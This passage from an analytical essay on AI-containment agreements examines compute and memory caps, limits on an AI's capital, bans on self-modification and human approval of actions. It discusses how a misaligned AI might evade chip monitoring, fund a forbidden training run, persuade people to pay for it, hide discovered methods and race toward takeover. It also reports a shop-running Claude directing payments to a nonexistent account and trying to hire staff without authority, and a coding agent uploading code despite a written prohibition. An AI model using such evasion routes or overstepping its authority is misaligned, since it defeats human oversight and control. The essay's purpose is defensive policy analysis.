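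The draft's limit of 1,280 GB doesn't stop anyone from loading a trillion-parameter model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of only a few, and that the weights of the top open models come to about 1,000 GB. To prevent loading, a cap could allow no more than 12 chips. If the violator stored each parameter in half a byte, usually at some loss of quality, seven chips would be enough and the cap would have to fall to six.

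MIRI can accept this gap because its draft is meant to prevent dangerous models from being trained, and its drafters consider existing models safe enough to keep running. A human–AI agreement can't rely on either point, since the party it restrains is a finished model that may already be dangerous. Barnett, one of the drafters, thinks that containing such a model would require monitoring even small clusters, and that this might be prohibitively difficult.

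### How better algorithms shorten the delay

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute. With the algorithms available when the agreement began, 16 chips would need five years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model would take a third as long a year later.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. MIRI cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that put it at a factor of about 3 a year, but notes that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 a year, drawn from that study, later work by Ho and an analysis by Aaron Scher, another of the drafters. These figures measure how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls, so they apply better to a violator catching up with existing models than to one trying to surpass them.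 The table includes two values between the extremes.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 5 years | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 16 times | 5 years | 16 weeks | 7 days |
| 60 times | 5 years | 30 days | 12 hours |

At the lowest rate, a response time of three months still leaves some margin after two years, but at the highest rate the margin is gone within one year. The bottom row probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that an exceptional pace continues during an agreement meant to slow AI development, and that a violator with 16 chips can use every improvement. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, partly because they shrink this margin. But if the violating system can do AI research itself, it may find improvements that nobody has published. Barnett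 considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a method once others know it.

Faster chips don't weaken the cap in the same way. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents, so the cap allows fewer chips as they get faster.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

Inspectors first have to find the chips. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide. But MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could be used to violate an agreement.

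Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. The draft lets people keep running existing models, so inspectors must be able to distinguish that from training new ones. They would start with continuous physical access to the chips and later use tamper-resistant devices built into them. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what it was doing.

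Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so slower cables hinder training more than ordinary use. High-end chips also behave differently under different workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari use this to look for hidden training in routine chip readings. Their paper is one of those described in MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference work. A developer might still try to disguise one kind of work as the other.

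Reliable proof is some way off. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three measures and argues that at least one would have to be in place before anyone could be confident of substantially slowing secret training:

- Operators prove that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of their chips' computing.
- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that a hidden run can't accumulate progress.
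- Inspectors recompute outputs closely enough to keep hidden data below 0.01 percent of what the channel could carry.

The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. The output check by Rinberg and colleagues, described under custody, had a limit just under 0.5 percent for one model. If that percentage measures the same thing as the one in the standard, the limit is about fifty times too loose.

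Even perfect checks of this kind would leave a gap in a human–AI agreement. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were running only an approved model and not training a new one, but the approved model is the party under suspicion. It could plan a violation or work on a better algorithm while the chips appeared to be doing what the operator had declared. People would have to read the model's outputs and review its actions to notice this.

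The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement can last. In an example by Gan, where computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, two states can sustain the pause until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs more than at least one of the states gains from cooperating. Verified safety research by both sides extends the pause to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

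### What the caps cost in useful work

The same computing capacity can serve customers or train a successor, so a tight cap limits both. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹² for a trillion-parameter model that uses all its weights for each token. Sixteen chips could then generate at most about 280 million tokens a day, or over 900,000 for each of 300 researchers, which may well be enough.

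Serving a public chatbot at the 500 billion tokens a day assumed for OpenAI in the discussion of custody would take 10²⁴ FLOP a day on such a model, as much as the largest training run the draft allows. A developer would need about 29,000 chips to do this, and if it stopped serving customers, it could use them to complete a forbidden run in a day. Many models need less compute because they use only part of their weights for each token. If a tenth of the weights were active, about 2,900 chips would be enough, and the same run would take ten days. Long reasoning that customers never see increases the compute needed.

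A cap may also reduce quality by limiting that reasoning. Current models can improve their answers by working on them for longer, which Barnett calls inference scaling. If capacity is fixed, a model that writes ten times as much before answering can handle only a tenth as many questions. The developer can accept longer queues, cut the reasoning short or switch to a smaller model. It is hard to say in general how much quality would be lost. MIRI notes that FLOP thresholds poorly capture how computing spent while a model runs affects its performance. Inference scaling also creates a risk, because a violator could use spare capacity to make an existing model more capable without any training. Barnett points out that if this took a great deal of computing, it might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

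A memory cap limits the size of the model rather than the amount of work it can do. If the cap is 640 GB, the memory of eight H100s, a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter won't fit, no matter how long it is given to run. Its users would have to choose a smaller or more heavily compressed model.

The main loss from the cap on training would be future research. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only around a million dollars, so the cap would affect many organisations besides the largest developers. MIRI acknowledges that too low a threshold would forgo "a huge amount of value". Its draft reduces the loss by letting people keep existing models, including those above the limit, and by allowing exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

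The drafters also considered a much stricter option, in which states would destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters were not convinced that the longer interval was worth losing everything the chips could still do, so they chose monitoring instead.

### Can the thresholds keep up?

Critics object that compute is a poor measure of what an agreement is meant to control. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, from the research arm of a company that develops language models, argues that factors other than compute affect a model's capabilities, and factors other than capability affect its risk. MIRI largely accepts the point about capability, since better data and algorithms can let a smaller training run produce the stronger model. It still defends compute thresholds because people can measure compute in advance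 and verify it from outside, which nobody can yet do for capability. For the breakout interval, the objection also has less force against caps on capacity and memory, because these slow every computation on the chips, whether or not anyone has judged its danger correctly.

The limits may also be far too strict. If danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, 16 chips would need about 2,500 years to reach that level at current efficiency, and the agreement could exempt much larger clusters. MIRI replies that nobody knows where danger begins, and compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake.

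The drafters respond to the criticism that caps are easily outgrown by pointing out that the thresholds can be lowered. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP with a review at least once a year, expecting that dangerous systems would need less computing over time. At the fastest estimated rate, the five-year delay would shrink to a month in the year between reviews. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency.

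Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. In *Article III* of the earlier treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members and can decide by majority if it fails to reach consensus within 24 hours. In MIRI's later draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block the change.

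Lowering the threshold also has a practical limit. To preserve the five-year delay while algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the exemption would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and a fifth of a chip after four. If algorithms became 60 times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about a quarter of a chip after one year. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so an exemption of a fifth or a quarter of a chip would bring some home computers under the agreement.

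## Caps on capital

An AI system with money can rent chips that nobody allotted to it, so a cap on its hardware won't hold for long without a cap on its capital. An agreement can write the term in four ways:

- The AI owns nothing, and everything it earns belongs to a person or company.
- The AI may own money but may spend only a set amount per day or month.
- The AI may spend freely but may never hold more than a set total.
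- Human trustees hold the money and decide when the AI may spend it.

Today's law resembles the ban on ownership. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* that coins in a future model's digital wallet would by default belong to its developer. He thinks banks probably can't legally open an account for an AI. But legal ownership matters little for the breakout interval, because an AI with a company's payment card can spend money it doesn't own. A cap therefore has to count all the money a system can direct.

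### What money buys

Suppose renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. At the useful speed assumed for the compute caps, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so it would cost about $1.4 million. A system would need far less money just to keep itself running. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples fits on 13 chips, which would cost $624 a day to rent.

Money also buys services and labour. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, $10,000 pays fifty people for an eight-hour day. They can pass identity checks, sign leases and move equipment, all of which are hard for a program to do alone. People who live on wages paid by an AI also have a reason to oppose shutting it down.

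### Why a spending limit delays more than a ceiling

A spending limit sets a minimum time for paying for a route:

funding time = cost of the route ÷ permitted spending per day.

Suppose an AI runs a business, has $20,000 a day left after expenses, and wants to spend $1.4 million on a forbidden training run. Its bank enforces the spending limit, and the AI can't tamper with the bank's systems.

| Term | Available on the first day | Time to spend $1.4 million |
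|---|---|---|
| No cap, with $1.4 million saved | $1.4 million | none |
| Ceiling of $500,000 on holdings | $500,000 | 45 days |
| Ceiling of zero | nothing | 70 days |
| Spending limit of $10,000 a day | $10,000 | 140 days |

Like the cap on Iran's uranium stock, a ceiling on capital limits how much the AI has when it breaks the agreement. The AI can still spend what it earns afterward, so even a ceiling of zero delays it by only 70 days. A spending limit continues to slow the AI after the violation, however much it has saved.

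The period a spending limit covers also matters. A limit of $300,000 a month allows the same average spending as $10,000 a day, but an AI could spend one month's allowance on the last day of the month and the next month's on the following day. It would then finish paying after about three months instead of four and a half. An AI could also spend a year buying prepaid computing time within the limit, then use it all at once. A spending limit therefore works better alongside a ceiling on holdings that includes prepaid computing time.

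The delay also shrinks as computing gets cheaper or algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the low estimate used for the compute caps, the 140-day delay falls to 47 days after one year. A limit of $10,000 a day hardly slows an escaped system that needs only $624 a day in rent to keep running. To stop such a system from running, the limit would have to be below $624 a day.

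### How well AI systems handle money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put versions of Claude in charge of a small shop at the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the first phase. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

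The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and stricter procedures, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business had also expanded to New York and London. These models are now at least a year old, so the results probably understate what current systems could earn.

The shop also shows how payment controls can work. The AI could create payment links for customers, but it had no payment interface of its own, so a human had to check each purchase. Anthropic also gave the AI shopkeeper an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the two AIs ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a reason to have people, or at least a very different system, enforce a spending cap.

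A spending limit has to count wages, debts and future purchases when the AI agrees to them. Otherwise the AI can commit far more than it is allowed to spend, because some commitments require no payment on the day they are made. After a report of shoplifting, the AI shopkeeper tried to hire an employee as a guard at $10 an hour, and backed down only when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. It and its manager were also ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

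Developers can drop human checks on purchases. In another experiment, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell employees' belongings on their behalf, and once the experiment began, the agents closed deals without asking anyone.

### Money that other people spend

An AI that can persuade people to give it money may not need to earn any. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group that chatted about something unrelated, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*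 (2026) also reports that language models outperform humans in donation appeals.

At 21.3 pence per conversation, raising £1 million would take about 4.7 million conversations. The median conversation lasted ten minutes, so 1,000 instances, each talking to one person at a time, could finish in about 33 days. Finding 4.7 million willing people would be much harder. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it wants to persuade. Their participants had also just received the money they gave away, and they gave it to a well-known charity. Four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. But an AI that found one rich supporter could skip most of those conversations.

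The donations went to the charity, so the AI never held the money and a cap on its holdings would not have applied to it. If supporters of the AI in the earlier example paid its suppliers $18,000 a day directly, the funding time under the $10,000 limit would fall from 140 days to 50. A cap on capital therefore has to cover money that people spend at the AI's request or for its benefit. This is hard to enforce because a supporter who rents chips looks like any other customer. Companies that rent out chips could identify their customers, as banks already must, but this wouldn't show whether an AI had asked a customer to pay.

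### The case for letting AIs own property

A tight cap may also make a violation more likely, because it leaves the AI with less to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that capable AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI without rights can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it once there is a better-behaved replacement, so it has little to lose by attacking. The two sides can't solve this with a contract not to attack each other, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

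Courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and it could sue if the humans refused to provide that time. Both sides gain from each trade, and an attack would end all future trade, so over a long enough series of trades peace becomes worth more than conflict. This only works if the AI can keep what it earns, which is why Salib and Goldstein would also give AIs property rights.

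A ceiling on holdings weakens this incentive most, because an AI that has reached the ceiling gains little from further trade. A spending limit preserves more of it, at least for a patient AI, because the AI's savings can keep growing. But those savings become dangerous if the AI ever gets around the limit.

The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even to an AI that is better at everything. They compare such an AI to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can save its computing time for work it values more. If it were instead short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy for itself.

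They take seriously the objection that a rich AI could gain power by paying for research that makes it more capable or by buying weapons and political influence. In their model, rights make little difference for very weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or for extremely powerful ones, which gain nothing from trade. Between these extremes, they expect that an AI without rights would almost certainly attack, so rights can only make conflict less likely or delay it. Rights would increase the danger if the AI used the delay to grow so powerful that it no longer needed people and could win with little loss to itself.

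To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to record how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. These duties affect whether an AI chooses to violate an agreement, but they don't slow it down afterwards. An AI that has decided to attack can ignore the penalties and spend everything it has saved, so a spending limit would still be useful.

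In an interview with Salib, Filan asked whether reputation could do much of what contracts do, since people often keep their word even when a deal is worth less than the cost of going to court. Salib agreed that reputation helps, but thought that it works best in small communities and that trade between strangers needs courts to enforce agreements. If reputation can do as much as Filan suggested, AIs might have reasons to cooperate without full property rights, and a cap on their capital would sacrifice less cooperation.

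One could also object that an AI may be harmless only because it is poor. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that lacks only money was never really under control, since it could get help by persuading people or making them promises. The fundraising experiment partly supports this. But raising money takes time, while an AI with savings can spend them on the first day, so wealth can still shorten the breakout interval.

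If AIs get economic rights, the law will need a way to tell one AI from another. A limit of $10,000 a day for each instance would let a system with 1,000 instances spend $10 million a day. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An agreement could apply the cap to the company, however many instances ran it. It would also have to limit the total across companies, because otherwise an AI could get around the cap by setting up several.

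### A trust that pays the AI

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris describe how people could pay a "schemer" to reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws it knows about. A schemer is a misaligned AI that acts strategically and undermines safety work. The paper considers schemers with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

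The payment would be a donation to a foundation, earmarked for that AI. Since an AI can't enforce a contract, trustees would represent its interests and could sign contracts on its behalf. As people confirmed that the AI was keeping its side of the deal, it could spend part of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until people had better tools and could judge the AI's past conduct.

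The AI can't access the money in escrow on the day it breaks the agreement, and it risks losing that money by breaking it. A trust can therefore preserve some of the incentive that Salib and Goldstein want without making much money available for a violation. The trustees would need to watch some permitted uses closely, though. For example, the AI could use computing power provided for reflecting on its values to plan a violation.

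The trustees might also give in to a persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also ran experiments on political opinions, in which AI was more persuasive than elite debaters they had coached. That advantage disappeared when they limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. Trustees could impose the same limits on requests for money, though nobody has tested this on trustees.

Redwood Research acknowledges that binding trustees to an AI's interests could be legally difficult, and that the AI may doubt it will ever be paid. More powerful AIs might ignore the offer and try to take over. The trust is therefore better suited to systems that are still too weak to expect a takeover to succeed.

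### What the caps cost in useful work

A spending limit can leave a small business almost unaffected. The AI manager of Anthropic's shop set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter, or about $170 a day. A spending limit of $200 a day would have allowed most of its ordinary purchases. With $200 a day, the AI would need 19 years to pay for the $1.4 million training run, and it could not afford to rent the 13 chips.

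An AI that buys materials for a large manufacturer might need to spend $1.4 million every day, and a limit that allowed this would delay the training run by only one day. The manufacturer could let the AI make large payments only to approved suppliers and keep a low limit for everything else, but it would then lose time whenever the AI found a better supplier and had to wait for approval.

Banning an AI from owning or spending anything has the greatest drawbacks. The AI can't buy supplies, sign contracts or run a business unless a person handles each transaction. People also can't pay it for keeping an agreement or fine it for breaking one.

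## Bans on self-modification

An AI system that can't get more chips or money can still become more dangerous by improving itself on the hardware it has. Better training code can produce a more capable system on the same chips, and that system may get past safeguards that stopped its predecessor. A ban on self-modification forbids an AI from changing its own weights, training, code or successor. Negotiators have to decide how much of this to prohibit, because AI systems already do much of the work of developing AI.

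| What the AI changes | Example | Effect on the breakout interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights | It trains itself further on examples it has chosen | It gains abilities or sheds restraints |
| The software around the model | It allows itself more attempts at each task, or switches off a log | It gets more out of the same weights, or people see less |
| Data and rewards for a successor | It writes or grades the examples from which the next model learns | The next model may share its goals |
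| AI research in general | It invents a training method that any developer could use | Every later system needs less computing to become dangerous |

A ban that covered only changes to the system's own weights would be easy to get around. Developers usually improve an AI by training a new model, so a system seeking a more capable version of itself would work on its successor instead. The successor might not share its goals, so a misaligned system would also have a reason to influence the data and rewards used to train it.

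### Three borderline cases

An AI that saves notes after one task and reads them before the next may perform better without any change to its weights. An agreement can treat such notes as persistent memory and limit them separately, unless a note contains a program that the AI later runs, because that program is part of its software.

An AI may also tune a smaller model for a customer, for example to sort insurance claims. Banning this because it changes another system's weights would stop a great deal of harmless business. The agreement could permit it as long as the tuned model is clearly less capable than the AI that tunes it. Size alone is a poor measure of capability, since a small model trained on a large one's answers can nearly match it in a narrow field. If that field is AI research, the AI will have built a model that can help it with that research.

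The hardest case for a ban on self-modification is an AI fixing a bug in its own training code. If a bug leaves the chips idle half the time, fixing it doubles the computing a training run gets from the same hardware, just as doubling the cap on chips would. The fix may take only one line, and a reviewer would correctly see it as an ordinary repair. The size and purpose of a change therefore don't show whether it matters, so the agreement has to define banned changes by which files the AI edits.

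A clause that settles all three cases might forbid the AI to alter its own weights, the software that runs or monitors it, or the data, rewards or code used to train any model of similar or greater ability, unless a person has approved that particular change. This is a narrow ban. A broad ban would drop the exception for approved changes and also forbid AI research in general.

### Why the last stretch can be the shortest

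The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better ones (recounted in Lermen, 2026). If it did, each improvement would speed up the next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five stages separate a harmless system from one that could gain an irreversible advantage, and that each stage requires the same amount of research. The first stage takes 12 months. If the rate of research stays constant, each later stage also takes 12 months. If each completed stage makes research one and a half times as fast, each stage takes two-thirds as long as the one before.

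| Stage | Constant rate | Rate rises by half after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 5.3 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| Total | 60 months | 31.3 months |

An agreement that halts development after stage 4 leaves 12 months at the constant rate but only 2.4 months at the rising rate. To leave about a year at the rising rate, it would have to halt development after stage 2, when 11.3 months remain.

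A ban on self-modification, like the limit on total training operations, restricts how capable a system can legally become before it breaks the agreement. It can't slow a system that has decided to break it, since that system will improve itself as fast as its hardware allows. The ban also makes self-improvement at stage 2 a violation that people can act on, instead of something they learn about at stage 4. Human researchers could still make the system more capable, so the ban needs to be combined with a limit on training runs.

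The stages don't have to get shorter. Research also becomes harder as people use up the easy ideas:

time for the next stage = time for this stage × (increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed).

The table assumes that every stage is equally hard. If each stage were 1.8 times as hard as the last, the first three would take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, even with AI speeding up research throughout. This slowing roughly matches the finding by Cunningham and co-authors that the feedback loops in AI research have so far been too weak to sustain themselves. If the stages did keep shortening, jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity might come every week or even every day, a scenario that the economics newsletter Noahpinion doesn't rule out.

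### From a red line to a speed limit

Chinese and Western scientists put self-improvement on a non-binding list of red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to it and help. The same red line covers building new systems "of similar or greater abilities", the test that the narrow clause above borrows. Because the wording covers what a system is able to do, a developer would have to show that its AI couldn't improve itself unaided, even if it had never tried.

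MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make some of this research illegal. It restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, better AI chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would classify such work as either controlled, which states must monitor, or banned, which they must prevent. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

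The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it partly because a single idea can undermine limits on computing with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Much of the proposed enforcement relies on monitoring researchers. MIRI's draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These methods would miss research by an AI running as a thousand instances, because none of them has an employment record. Another check in the draft would still work. Inspectors would confirm that permitted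 training runs use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, whether a person or an AI devised it. But an AI that found a better method could conceal it until it broke the agreement.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), but asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later assessed their argument and found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It found it much less clear how far this would accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it would be, but still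 thought some preparation worthwhile. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because he expected China to carry on (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next one, and let a qualified agency extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work.

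In the worked example, a 90-day wait would lengthen the last stage from 2.4 months to 5.4 if all work stopped during the wait. No stage could then take less than three months, however fast research became. A 14-day wait would add only about half a month. In practice, researchers could keep working with the older model, so the real delay would be shorter.

### How much AI research AI already does

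By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work, and none of it was fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

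Anthropic has reported that Claude made training code run 52 times as fast in a test, and that it writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its systems. Neither figure means that AI development has sped up by as much. If half of a project's time goes into a step that becomes 52 times as fast, the whole project becomes slightly less than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit, since human review of the code is now the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

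How fast models improve matters more for the breakout interval. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low.

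METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

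The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the benchmarks may exaggerate real progress because their tasks are easy to mark, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff put their own productivity gain at about twelvefold, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

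Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details might show other developers how to go faster.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expects to build. The documentation for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, puts it below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, thinks both statements can be true, since the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

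The doubling surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the upload limits described under custody, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the newsletter thezvi. A 12-month interval based on the old pace would shrink to about six months if a violator could work at the new one. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also thinks the trend is unlikely to stall.

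### What each version of the ban would stop

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain over the old pace, Anthropic without AI would improve its models at about 1.2 times that pace, instead of twice. Progress that takes a year with AI would take 20 months. Supporters of a pause would count this as a benefit, but a ban that slowed progress this much would also stop other work.

| The ban covers | What it would stop today |
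|---|---|
| The AI's own weights | Little, as long as people start and supervise the training |
| Also the software around the model | Repairs that the AI makes to its own tools |
| Also the data, rewards and code for successors | Much of the coding and testing that AI does for its developer |
| Also AI research in general | Safety research by AI, and better methods for tuning customers' models |

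The loss of automated safety research may be the most serious of these drawbacks. Anthropic's alignment team has made automating this research a central aim, and the company's 14-day rule exempts safety work because people would otherwise have to study increasingly capable models without AI help. MIRI's drafters expect to lose less, arguing that early systems may not be able to solve the safety problem quickly, and that more capable systems might but would be more dangerous to build.

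A ban would also slow routine updates. If people have to write every repair themselves, security flaws stay open longer, including flaws in the equipment that limits outgoing data. A ban strict enough to delay self-improvement could therefore speed up a theft of the weights.

### Approved updates and how they leak

A narrow ban, covering only work done without human approval, would avoid most of these losses. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, but Anthropic still uses Claude for research under supervision. Nearly all the work behind the figures above would remain legal if people approved the results. Developers would still repair known flaws, and safety researchers would keep their most capable assistant.

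A developer can also build a narrow ban into its computers. The AI's account can read the training code and propose changes, but it has no permission to alter the code, the weights or the logs, and an alarm goes off if an unauthorised training run starts. Written rules are weaker. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that one of its author's coding agents twice uploaded code despite a prohibition in capital letters in its rules file. The article treats Anthropic's 14-day wait as the same kind of rule on a larger scale. Anthropic decides what counts as exempt safety work, and much research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, serves both safety and capability.

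Approval is also only as good as the review behind it. A person approving 200 changes in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. As the AI proposes changes faster, the developer either waits for its reviewers or lets them check each change less carefully.

Even careful review would not close the largest gap in the ban, which is AI-assisted research led by people. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions still play a small part. The pace of progress still doubled, so a narrow ban in force since 2025 would have prevented little of the acceleration. The AI may also learn from research it is allowed to do. If it discovers an improvement and doesn't report it, it has done part of the work of a breakout before violating the agreement, like a state that enriches uranium in advance.

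Other developers may not accept the ban. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A law could bind every developer, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would then depend entirely on the regulator, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules.

A broad ban would in theory close more of these gaps, but inspectors who check how chips are used can't easily tell whether an approved model is doing forbidden research. MIRI's drafters could set this difficulty aside in August 2025, when existing systems didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much, but METR's findings make it harder to set aside now.

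A narrow ban could instead require people to estimate, before approving an update, how long the updated system would need to reach an irreversible advantage, and to refuse the update if that is less time than they need to respond. In the worked example with the rising rate, 11.3 months remain after stage 2 and 5.9 after stage 3. If people need six months to respond, they would have to refuse any update that takes the system to the end of stage 3. Estimates of the current pace range from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, so they would be wise to use 3 in their calculations.

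## Human approval of external actions

Custody, caps and a ban on self-modification leave an AI system free to misuse the access it needs for its work. An AI that handles a company's email can write to anyone, and one that maintains a hospital's servers can switch them off. Under an approval term, the system must wait for a person's consent before taking an external action, meaning one with effects outside its workspace, such as sending a message, spending money or changing another system. It can still read, calculate and write drafts without asking.

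Negotiators can choose among four grades of approval:

| What a person approves | Example | What can go ahead unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One email to one supplier | Nothing, if the reviewer reads every request |
| A class of actions | All emails to listed suppliers | Anything an email to a supplier can contain |
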